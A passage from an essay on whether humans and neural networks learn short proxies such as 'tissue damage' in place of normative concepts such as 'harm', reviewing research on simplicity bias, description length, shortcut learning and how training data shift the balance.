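Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, doubts that formal simplicity guides human learning. He argues that it is generally unrelated to what people find easy, which depends on the mental mechanisms they have. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more readily than that it consists of the same shape twice, though mirroring a shape takes one more operation than repeating it. Animals quickly associate a taste with sickness and a sound with pain, but struggle to associate a taste with pain or a sound with sickness. These associations are all equally simple in form, so formal simplicity can't explain the difference.

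Seven-month-old babies can learn a pattern such as "dubaba", in which the last syllable repeats the one before. Adults learn patterns of this type in vowels but tend to miss them in consonants, while rats learn both equally well. Adults also fail to notice the pattern in word triplets such as noun, noun, verb, even though they know which words are nouns and can learn the same pattern when the categories are animals and clothes.

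These cases refute the view that a single measure of length, fixed without regard to the learner, predicts what is easy to learn, but they don't refute Feldman. He assigned the features of his amoebas to roles in the formula at random, so the machinery for perceiving them was the same on average for simple and complex species, and length still mattered. The two sets of results are consistent if people penalise length in a code that differs between domains. Endress accepts something close to this when he says a workable measure of complexity has to start from the operations real learners have.

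For norms, the domain could matter more than the number of features. If people are innately disposed to notice injury or who got more, as rats seem disposed to link taste with sickness, then "harm" and "unfair" may have short descriptions in the human code but long ones in a machine's. Experiments with the amoebas can't test this, because people have no evolved interest in the shading of a nucleus.

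### Scoring people and language models on one scale

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares people's categories with those of more than 40 language models. The human data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and come from classic 1970s experiments in which people judged, for instance, whether a robin or a bat is a good example of a bird. For the models, the researchers used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group words by the lists of numbers that represent them in each model.

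They scored each grouping C of N items X by

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

where β sets the balance between the two terms and was 1 in the comparison. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

I(X; C) = log2 N − (1/N) Σ n_c log2 n_c

with n_c items in group c. Eight animals in one group give 0 bits, two groups of four give 1 bit, and eight groups of one give 3 bits. Finer groups therefore raise the first term. They lower the second, because their members are more alike. A low score means that a grouping is coarse and yet keeps similar things together.

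The models' groups agreed with people's categories far better than chance, scoring about 0.55 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models were much worse at matching people's judgements of which members are typical, with correlations mostly below 0.2. Their groups also had lower scores than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, whereas people accept some inefficiency in return for richer and more flexible concepts.

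I don't think the scores support that conclusion. K-means is designed to minimise the average squared distance to the centre of each group, which is the second term of L. It also works on the model's own representations. Nobody fitted the human categories to those representations, so they would probably score worse even if people compressed their own experience perfectly. Carr and colleagues cite several studies in which human vocabularies for colour, kinship and containers come close to the best possible balance between simplicity and informativeness, on measures designed for those domains. L also leaves out the number of bits needed to define a group, so it can't show whether people prefer short definitions.

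If a fairer comparison gave the same result, however, people would be keeping distinctions that take more bits to encode than they save, perhaps because they use categories to decide what to do as well as to predict. Taking a bicycle with its owner's permission looks much like taking it without, so a learner that grouped acts by overall resemblance might put the two together, but people keep them apart. Premise 3 would then be weaker for people than for models, and human success with norms would be poor evidence that a model would succeed.

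### Moral rules from a few examples

In work on moral rules published in 2016, Shaun Nichols and colleagues examined a different kind of preference, the *size principle*. If a teacher picks examples at random from everything a rule forbids, each example has a probability of 1 divided by the number of forbidden acts. A narrow rule therefore makes the examples more probable than a broad one that also fits. Suppose a child sees people scolded for putting toys on the stairs. The rule might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving toys that someone else put there. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases, four examples of people putting toys there favour the narrow rule by 2^4, or 16 to 1.

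The size principle can cancel a simplicity prior or add to it. Take "murder" and its shorter proxy "killing", and suppose for illustration that half of all killings are murders. Each murder that a teacher picks as an example doubles the odds in favour of "murder", so 20 examples make up for a definition that is 20 bits longer. "Harm" is in the opposite position, because its proxy, "tissue damage", is narrower. If half of all harms damage tissue, every cut or burn in the clerk's accident reports doubles the odds in favour of the proxy, and forty reports give it another 40 bits. (In the opening example the odds stayed fixed because that learner only predicted labels for acts it was given, and assumed nothing about how anyone had chosen them.)

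After only one example of somebody deliberately bringing about a forbidden outcome, people in these experiments inferred that the rule didn't cover merely allowing it. In the toy example, one example would give odds of only 2 to 1, so participants must have expected narrow rules from the start. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols argued in 2017 that people acquire this expectation from the rules they already know. Participants who had first learned three rules against allowing an outcome were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing one. So even the prior over moral rules depends on the learner's model W and can change within a single experiment.

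### Ideals inside animal concepts

People's concepts of kinds already contain standards, although the argument treats kinds and norms as separate categories to learn. *How "is" shapes "ought" for folk-biological concepts* (Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo, 2022) examines why people think that zebras not only have stripes but should have them. In four studies with 591 participants, people tended to explain common features by a function, such as camouflage. These explanations affected which animals seemed typical and led people to say that members of the species ought to have the feature. The effect was weaker when the function had played no part in making the feature common.

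Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo review earlier research with similar findings. Landscapers consider tall trees that aren't weedy more typical. People think something is probably wrong with a dog that doesn't bark, but not with one that has no collar, even if collars are common. A person's concept of "zebra" therefore has some normative content that a purely zoological definition would miss.

Most of these standards are instrumental, such as the standard that a chair shouldn't collapse. A learner who already knows what a feature is for needs hardly any extra bits to encode such a standard. But people sometimes draw moral conclusions from function too. According to other work in the review, some people who think that humans exist to reproduce judge those who choose not to as immoral. People also often infer that a practice is good because it is common, and young children make this inference even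 more reliably than adults.

Human learners adopt "what people usually do" as a proxy for "what people ought to do". The proxy is a short description, and it agrees with the norm in most of the cases a child meets. I think this is the best evidence here that the argument's conclusion sometimes holds for people, although it doesn't show that they adopt the proxy because it is short. They may also adopt it because common practice is easier to observe than goodness, or because copying it usually keeps a child out of trouble.

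None of these experiments compares how people learn a kind with how they learn a norm of the same length. Feldman's materials would make that possible. One group could learn which of eight creatures belong to a species, and another group which of eight acts a village forbids. The creatures and the acts would each differ in three features, and both categories would have the same logical form. If the village's rule proved harder to learn, Boolean complexity could not explain the difference. A second version could hide some of the labels, so that a short boundary and a longer one both fit, and test whether people choose the short one as often for forbidden acts as for creatures.

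## Simplicity bias in neural networks

Researchers can measure a neural network's prior directly, before training, because a network with random settings already computes some function. Psychologists have to infer a person's prior from their answers.

### From parameters to functions

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Each setting of the parameters gives one function, and many settings can give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, call this correspondence the *parameter-function map*. Drawing parameters at random defines a prior over functions, where P(f) is the probability that a draw gives the function f.

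They sampled this prior for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. Some functions came up repeatedly, whereas if all were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The frequencies fit a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the second most common has half that probability, the third has a third of it, and so on. Extended to every function, the curve implies that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, though sampling could not test most of that range.

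All the common functions were simple. To measure a function's complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote its 128 answers as a string and used *Lempel-Ziv* compression, which in effect counts the new patterns in the string from start to end. A function's probability, P(f), also correlated with the size of its smallest Boolean formula, which is close to the measure Feldman used for his amoebas. The measures differed somewhat in which regularities they detected.

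### Why complex functions have to be rare

A counting argument explains part of this result. Suppose a network computes f with a probability of at least 1/1,024. At most 1,024 functions can be that probable, since the probabilities add up to 1. One can therefore specify f by describing the network, listing its functions from most to least probable, and giving f's position in the list, which takes ten bits. If c bits are enough to describe the network's layout and the way of drawing its parameters, K(f) is at most about 10 + c. In general,

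K(f) ≤ log2(1/P(f)) + c

so a function with a long description can't have a high probability. Since nobody can compute K, researchers use a version with a compression measure K̃ in its place:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

The argument requires the network's layout to have a short description, which it normally does, because a few lines of code can specify millions of units. The argument doesn't prove that networks have any bias, since a network that produced all 2^128 functions equally often would also satisfy the bound. The evidence that ordinary networks favour simple functions comes from sampling those networks.

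### Weakening the bias

A network that favours simple functions and generalises well might generalise well for some other reason. Testing this requires changing the bias and seeing how the errors change. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*.

They again used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, but with a network of ten layers of 40 units each. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a fixed curve, the *activation function*. They chose the S-shaped curve tanh because it let them weaken the bias towards simple functions by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution. They varied the spread of the weights from 1 to 8 and estimated P(f) from 100 million draws.

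They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training labels perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with a weight spread of 1 made far fewer errors than networks with a spread of 8 when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

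The function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically learned something more complex than the target. The strongly biased network's result matches the argument about norms, which predicts that a network will fit every label with a function that is too simple.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. It still nearly always produced complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−K), this growth cancels the fall in probability, and a random draw is about as likely to have a complexity of 20 bits as of 120. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at complexity K grows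 as 2^(0.2K). A complexity of 120 bits is then 2^20, or about a million, times as likely as one of 20 bits, even though each 20-bit function is still far more probable than each 120-bit one.

With a spread of 1, the measured distribution over complexities was nearly flat. The 2025 paper concludes that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions, while the 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, claimed only that the bias was strong enough to counteract this growth. The preprint's more cautious wording fits the result better, since the distribution was only nearly flat. Under either wording, the bias is roughly the simplicity prior in premise 3.

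In a further test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's errors but had little effect on the strongly biased network, which rarely learned the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

They also predicted what trained networks would learn. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit m random training examples. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits all m with probability (1 − ε)^m. The predictions closely matched the functions that trained networks found. On photographs and handwritten digits, where nobody can calculate all of these quantities, a wider spread of initial weights again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate.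 Giving a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of the strongly biased network.

The prior also yields a guarantee. Let P(U) be the probability that random parameters fit all m training labels. If a learner picks among the fitting functions in proportion to P(f), then with 95% confidence its expected error rate ε on new cases from the same source satisfies

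−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(40m)) / (m − 1)

With 1,000 yes-or-no labels and no bias, P(U) is 2^−1000 and the formula allows an error rate of up to 51%, which is no better than guessing. If the bias suits the data well enough to raise P(U) to 2^−100, the limit falls to 7.7%. This bound, like the earlier one for a learner that picks the shortest rule, doesn't cover cases from a different source, such as the clerk's first sacking.

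### Simple functions that rarely turn up

The bound limits the probability of complex functions but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are probable. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple outputs with low probability in every system they studied and note the same pattern in earlier work on machine learning.

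One of their systems turns economic time series into strings of 16 digits, writing 1 when a value is above the series' average and 0 when it is below. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones gets the same complexity score as a row of ones with a single zero in the middle, but the first string was about a thousand times more common. Any steadily rising series produces the first pattern, while the second needs one very low value among many high ones.

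Solomonoff's prior is defined using a universal machine, so a string with a 20-bit program has a probability of at least 2^−20. A more limited system may have no short way to produce the same string. A neural network of fixed size is limited in this way, so it won't necessarily favour a concept that has a short definition.

Alaskandarani and Dingle measured how much this matters by guessing that the simpler of two outputs is more probable. When random inputs had generated both outputs, the guess was right 78–82% of the time, depending on the system. When they picked outputs evenly from all those the system had produced, it was right only 63–80% of the time. The results differ because the few outputs close to the bound account for most of the probability. Comparing "harms someone" with "causes tissue damage" is more like the second case, since a philosopher picked the two categories rather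 than generating them with a random network.

### Biases that depend on the design

The bias also varies with the network's design. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared many kinds of untrained network by how well their functions compress, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate them, and their *frequency*, or how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes. Networks with the popular activation function ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, nearly always computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, larger weights and more layers made the functions much more complex. Width made no difference, but layer normalisation and residual connections, both common in modern networks, tended to make the functions simpler, while multiplying internal signals together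 tended to make them more complex.

They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless as a learner. So not all neural networks have a simplicity bias, but the ones people use do, probably because engineers kept the designs that worked.

In one experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a coloured band beside it. During training, the brightness of the band and the value of the digit both predicted the label. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the band. Adjusting the activation functions to favour more complex functions made networks better at using the digit, but beyond a certain point they got worse at that too. For hard problems, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting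 simple solutions because they probably rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training data. It uses a deliberately weak network to detect such shortcuts. If that network can solve the problem, the data probably contain one.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, let an algorithm design the activation function for each task. For image classification, the algorithm started from ReLU and arrived at something very like GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and accuracy hardly improved. When the network had to output the value of a pictured digit as a number instead of choosing a class, with the same pictures and right answers, new activation functions helped considerably, and the resulting networks computed more complex functions. New activation functions also helped on tables of data, where a small change such as a different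 day of the week can change the answer abruptly. I suspect many moral categories are like this, since adding "with the owner's permission" to a description can turn a theft into a loan.

On one set of images, networks with different activation functions had the same measured complexity but different accuracy. Complexity therefore only partly explains which functions a network tends to learn.

### Training compared with sampling

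P(f) describes random draws, but engineers train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that training is almost equally likely to reach any of the parameter settings that fit the data. If so, the more of those settings produce a given function, the more likely training is to result in it.

Good evidence supports this as an approximation. Earlier work that Mingard and colleagues cite found that training and random sampling favour much the same functions across many data sets and network designs. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues found that small networks with random parameters generalise about as well as trained ones, provided they fit the training data.

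But gradient descent may add further biases. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which networks first learn something close to a linear rule, which weighs and adds the inputs, and only later learn more complex functions. In one of these studies, networks kept relying on a feature that separated the classes with a single threshold, even when a feature that needed several thresholds separated them by a wider margin. Gradient descent can also reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the simplicity bias of random networks. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about why networks generalise at all than about which of two closely competing functions a large model will learn.

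### Simplicity as room in parameter space

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures complexity without compressing a list of answers. It starts from all the parameter settings whose error is within some tolerance ε of a given solution's error. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ C × ε^λ

where C is a constant and λ is the *learning coefficient*. (The full formula has an extra factor that varies much more slowly.) When λ is small, the region stays relatively large, so the parameters don't need to be precise. Stating them takes about λ × log2(1/ε) bits.

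In a model with two parameters and a tolerance of 1/256, if the error rises in every direction away from the best setting, as in a bowl, λ is 1 and the setting takes about 8 bits to specify. If one parameter makes no difference, the bowl becomes a valley, λ is 1/2 and 4 bits are enough. Some more irregular shapes have a λ of 1/4 and need only 2 bits. In the bowl-shaped case, λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far lower because many changes to the parameters leave the output almost unchanged.

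*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this with MDL by proving that some two-part code can describe n data points using only about λ × log2(n) more bits than a code based on the true probabilities. With a λ of 100 and a million data points, the excess is about 2,000 bits. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can express the true probabilities exactly, neither of which is realistic for language.

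They then tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's parameters to coarser and coarser grids until its prediction error rose by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ needed a finer grid. For much of training, the relationship between estimated λ and the bits required was nearly linear. A straight-line fit, which left out some training stages, explained at least 98% of the variation in the models shown. Estimates of λ depend heavily on the settings of the estimation method, and nobody knows the true values for models of this size.

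In this code, a hypothesis is simple if it occupies a large volume of parameter space. That volume is closely related to P(f), the share of parameter space that produces the function f. Claiming on this basis that networks prefer simple hypotheses would be nearly circular, because a random draw lands more often in a larger region. Mingard and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring a function's complexity from its outputs, not its frequency. In the Pythia experiment, rounding provides an independent check on λ, but it measures the complexity of the whole model, not how many bits go to gold or to harm.

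### Function, program and parameters

When people call a network's solution simple, they may mean the function it computes, a program that someone could write to replace it, or the parameters it uses. *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls the simplicity of the replacement program *re-writing simplicity* and distinguishes it from *parameter simplicity*.

A function can have a short program and still be hard for a neural network to learn. Teney and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add up a list of whole numbers, divide the total by M and report whether the remainder was at most half of M. A program for this takes one line, and changing M from 10 to 4 shortens it by one character. But with a smaller M, the right answer alternates more rapidly as the total increases. ReLU networks solved the task when M was 10. When M was 7 or 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones.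 Some networks that favoured more complex functions solved all three versions.

Networks that compute the same function can use different numbers of parameters. One network might memorise all 128 answers to a seven-input problem, while another might compute them by a rule. Their lists of answers are identical and so have the same Lempel-Ziv complexity, but more of the memorising network's parameters must be set precisely.

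A network that already recognises people can reuse that ability and may need only a few more parameters to recognise smiles, but a replacement program has to include the recogniser for people as well. The argument about norms is therefore unreliable if premise 2 relies on the replacement program being long while premise 3 relies on a bias about functions or parameters.

### From bits and pixels to gold and harm

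Mingard and colleagues measured complexity over strings of bits, so a concept's measured complexity depends on what the bits stand for. If one of the seven inputs recorded whether anyone ended up worse off, the function for "harms someone" would just copy that input, and an ordinary network would learn it easily. If the inputs recorded only blows, blood and shouting, they might not determine the right answer at all, just as a photograph doesn't determine whether an object is solid gold or gilded. We therefore can't conclude that a preference for simple functions of pixels favours gold over harm unless someone shows that gold is the simpler function of pixels.

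None of these studies shows that, and the calculation would be very difficult. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, so a complete list of answers, one for each possible image, would need 2^24,576 entries. Researchers have to use samples or indirect measures. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures relied on carefully controlled datasets, and nobody has such a dataset for harm.

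A modern language model also starts from pretrained parameters, rather than random ones, when it is trained on the six labelled acts. *Pretraining* on a vast amount of text has already given it a model of the world, W, and training on the labels adjusts those parameters. The adjustment can be small. Urdshals and colleagues cite the example of RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, for which tuning just 200 numbers was enough to reach 90% of full performance on one new task. At 16 bits each, those numbers take 3,200 bits, compared with over five billion for the whole model. The new function is simple given the pretrained model, although a program that computed it from scratch might be enormous.

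The counting argument for the bound changes in the same way. If someone makes random changes to a pretrained model, her description of the starting point has to include all its parameters, so c is no longer small and the original bound rules out almost nothing. But if W is given, the argument works as before:

K(f|W) ≤ log2(1/P_W(f)) + c

where P_W(f) is the probability that a random change to the pretrained model makes it compute f. What limits a concept's probability is now its conditional complexity, so a long full definition needn't make it improbable.

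This is still only an upper bound, so a concept that is short given W could be improbable for some other reason. A researcher could investigate this with a version of the Mingard experiment: make many small random changes to a pretrained model, keep the versions that label all six acts correctly, and have each one label the sacking. The share that label it "harmless" would estimate how strongly the model's prior favours tissue damage over harm, and the researcher would not need to calculate the length of either concept.

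## How training data weigh against simplicity

That experiment would show which concept a model favours before any label separates the two. A report of a sacking labelled "harmful" separates them, because a sacking can harm someone without damaging tissue, and the odds between the two concepts start to change. If the learner assumes that every label follows the rule exactly, one such report eliminates "causes tissue damage". But a learner that expects a few wrong labels can keep that shorter rule and treat the sacking's label as a mistake.

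### The cost of exceptions

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use MDL to work out when keeping the short rule becomes too expensive. A learner that has to encode N labels chooses the model p that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the model in bits and D(p) is the average number of bits per label that it wastes compared with the best possible predictions. The learner pays the first cost once and the second for every example. A short, inaccurate rule is therefore cheapest for a small data set, and a longer, accurate one for a large data set. A simplicity prior covers only the first term.

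Suppose that a proxy category takes 100 bits and the intended normative category takes 400. The labels follow the intended category exactly, and the proxy gets a fraction ε of them wrong. A learner using the proxy does best to trust it with a confidence of 1 − ε, which wastes

D = ε log2(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log2(1/(1 − ε))

bits per example. If ε is 2%, this comes to about 0.141 bits. The intended category costs 300 bits more to state, so it becomes the cheaper choice after 300/0.141, or about 2,100 examples.

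| How often the categories disagree in training | Bits wasted per example | Examples before the proxy loses | Separating cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.141 | 2,100 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 26,000 | 26 |
| 0.01% | 0.00147 | 204,000 | 20 |
| Never | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

The number of examples rises almost a hundredfold from the first row to the third, but the number of separating cases needed falls only from 42 to 20. To overcome a 300-bit handicap, the learner needs a few dozen cases that distinguish the two categories, and the other examples contribute almost nothing.

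A smaller handicap takes fewer examples to overcome. The hypothetical gap of 20 bits between "harms someone" and "causes tissue damage" would take about 140 examples if the two concepts disagreed on 2% of them, so only three would be cases such as sackings, where they disagree. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can shrink the handicap, which is expected if the relevant description lengths are K(c|W).

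### When the labels are wrong

The calculation assumes that every label is right. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, both categories mispredict some of them, the difference between the two shrinks to about 0.072 bits per example, and the learner should keep the proxy for about 4,200 examples instead of 2,100. The calculation also assumes that the learner knows how often the proxy fails. A learner that was 99.99% confident in the proxy would need more bits to encode each failure and should abandon the proxy after about 1,100 examples.

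Labelling errors matter far more when they fall on cases where the intended category and the proxy disagree. Suppose these cases are all sackings and make up 2% of accident reports, and the people filling in the reports mark half of them "harmless". Both categories then mismatch 1% of the labels, so the simplicity prior favours the shorter one however many reports arrive.

A third category can also delay the learner's switch to the intended one. Suppose that "causes tissue damage or job loss" takes 140 bits and removes three quarters of the proxy's errors. The learner will switch to this patched version after about 420 examples, sooner than it would have reached the intended category. But the patched version makes so few mistakes that the learner needs about 5,700 examples to switch from it to the intended category. Adding many sackings to the training data would speed up the first switch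 but not the second, which depends on cases such as public humiliation.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested whether neural networks switch when the formula predicts. The networks had to classify handwritten digits as 5 or more, or less than 5. Each digit was red or green, and each picture came from one of two *environments*. Red meant 5 or more in one environment and less than 5 in the other.

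In the first scenario, three quarters of the pictures came from one environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The shape of the digit always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. Relying on colour takes about 0.81 extra bits per label, and the theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have many.

To calculate the switching point, the researchers needed the length of each rule in the network's own code. They trained networks on a growing set of examples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the bits wasted on each new label before the network had learned the feature. A rule therefore counts as simple if the network learns it quickly. For example, if a network guesses blindly for 100 labels and then gets everything right, the rule is about 100 bits long.

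The researchers measured each feature on its own before predicting what would happen when the features competed, so the test isn't circular. To find out which feature a trained network was using, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and recorded how much accuracy fell.

Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was less reliable. They switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it covers only models that use a single type of feature.

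This is good evidence for the formula in a very simple setting. The pictures were 32 pixels square and the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. Measuring a rule's length requires training a new network for each size of data set, which would take an enormous amount of computation for a large language model.

### Shortcuts

Researchers call reliance on a proxy of this kind *shortcut learning* (*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained four standard image networks on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. A zero always came with a car, and a one always came with a truck. The networks learned to use only the digit. Replacing the vehicle with one from the other class had no effect on their answers, although one of the networks could tell cars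 from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had nothing else to go on.

Since the digit and the vehicle always indicated the same label in training, this result belongs in the last row of the table. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calls such a training set *underspecified*. The learner needs further information, such as a few pictures of the digit one with a car.

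Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the formula. They gave small networks one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complicated features that were always right. The networks relied only on the simple feature and got about 5% of new cases wrong. When the simple feature was absent, the networks could learn the complicated ones perfectly from the same number of examples.

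A simple feature that is 95% reliable needs about 0.29 extra bits per label, so a large enough data set should have made it worthwhile to switch to the complicated feature. But the result doesn't clearly refute the theory. If a network has to guess through half of the examples before it learns the complicated feature, that feature needs about half a bit per example on the measure that Marty and colleagues use, which is still more than the simple one needs.

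### Concepts that a model has but does not use

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT, a 2018 language model. After training on examples of which sentences imply which others, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet other researchers could determine who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. BERT was in the same position as the clerk with her accident reports.

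Their explanation combines how easily a model can extract each feature with how often the training examples separate the two by showing the proxy without the intended feature. They measured ease of extraction in bits, much as Marty and colleagues later did. In one experiment, small networks classified sequences of ten numbers, and the proxy was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended rule was "contains a 1", which is equally easy to extract, the networks learned it perfectly even when only 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples separated it from the proxy. When the intended rule was "the first number equals the last", the networks failed even when a large share of the examples did so.

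This harder rule had a measured length of about 398,000 bits. Listing 200,000 yes-or-no labels takes only 200,000 bits, so a learner that minimised total length would not have adopted the rule on this data set. A person would describe the rule in six words, but the network had no short way to compare two numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Developers usually train language models further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model receives a score for its output instead of a correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in this kind of training. They rewarded GPT-2, a small language model, for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively otherwise. When that feature was easy to extract, the model learned to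 use it instead of the proxy without any counterexamples. For three harder features, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

All of these counterexamples contained the proxy without the intended feature. They taught the models not to rely on the proxy alone, but in most of the tasks the models still did badly on prompts with the intended feature and no proxy. Similarly, a learner who saw hundreds of surgical operations labelled "harmless", all of which damage tissue, might still not know whether a sacking is harmful, because the rule "harm is tissue damage outside a hospital" also fits those labels. The disagreement rate in the table doesn't distinguish cases with only the proxy from cases with only the intended feature, and a learner needs examples of both.

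### Better rules that training does not find

An ideal compressor searches every possible rule, but gradient descent can miss a better rule than the one it finds. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied this with *parity* rules, whose answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of 1s. He compared ordinary layered networks with transformers, the design behind current language models.

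Given two such rules of different reliability, both designs used the more reliable one in every version of the task once they had at least 80,000 examples, which agrees with the formula. In a harder test, the inputs contained five easy rules, each right 60% of the time, and one perfectly reliable rule. With 8,000 training examples, both designs usually failed to use the perfectly reliable rule if it involved ten or more bits. When each training step used fresh examples, the ordinary networks improved, but the transformers often got worse.

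A programmer would consider the exact rule very short. If the input has fourteen bits and seven of them matter, specifying those seven takes about 12 bits. Even the best combination of the five weak rules would waste about 0.87 bits per label, assuming their errors are independent. A learner that searched through programs should therefore switch to the exact rule within perhaps a hundred examples. But parity is hard for neural networks to learn because identifying only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve accuracy, so gradient descent has no partial progress to build on.

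Transformers could even do worse with more data when a single rule was always right. Within 10,000 training steps, they learned a sixteen-bit rule from 8,000 repeated examples, but they failed on rules of more than ten bits when every step used fresh examples. Paren attributes this to slower training, and allowing more steps for larger data sets removed much of the effect. His models were small, and the two designs differed in size and settings, so the comparison between them is rough. Still, the results show that although the crossover calculation gives the point at which a better rule is worth having, a real network may learn that rule much later or never.

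The strength of a signal can matter as well as its length. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) considers a linear model that receives two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the proxy. The intended feature has strength β_c, the proxy has strength β_s, and the proxy agrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The condition for the proxy to dominate is

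β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

A proxy that agrees with 95% of the labels dominates the intended feature if it is more than 1.11 times as strong. At 75% agreement, it has to be more than twice as strong. The rule based on the proxy and the rule based on the intended feature are equally short, since each uses one number. An injury that takes up most of an accident report could therefore have an advantage over a job loss mentioned in the last line, even if the two concepts have equally short descriptions.

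### When more data make things worse

The formula also predicts the opposite failure, which Marty and colleagues produced in their second scenario. They made the digit's shape less reliable by flipping 15% of the labels, and used equal numbers of pictures from the two environments so that colour alone was useless. They also added a strip of black and white pixels down the side of each picture, drawn from a separate set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment, interpret the colour correctly and predict every label, including the flipped ones.

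Networks trained on moderate amounts of data relied on the shape of the digit. With more data, they switched to the patterns and colours, which would mislead them in any new environment. The switch required more data when there were more patterns to memorise. Here the simplicity bias favoured the intended rule, and an intermediate amount of data worked best.

For a normative category, the environment might be a particular group of raters. Suppose the raters have a house style that takes another 2,000 bits to describe and makes them depart from the intended category in 1% of cases, and the proxy disagrees with the intended category in a different 2%. The learner will use the proxy up to about 2,600 examples, then the intended category up to about 25,000, and then the raters' house style. The earlier comparison between common usage and what raters reward worked the same way, but with much shorter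 descriptions.

More labels from the same office help keep the learner from mistaking tissue damage for the intended category, but they eventually teach it the office's habits. Labels from many offices help with both problems if the offices have different habits.

### Kinds lose to proxies too

The formula doesn't refer to values, so models should also learn proxies in place of natural kinds and artefacts under the same conditions, and they do. In Shah and colleagues' example of telling swans from bears, "white" is a much simpler rule than any rule about shape, and it fails only on polar bears. Marty and colleagues mention classifiers that sort water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background.

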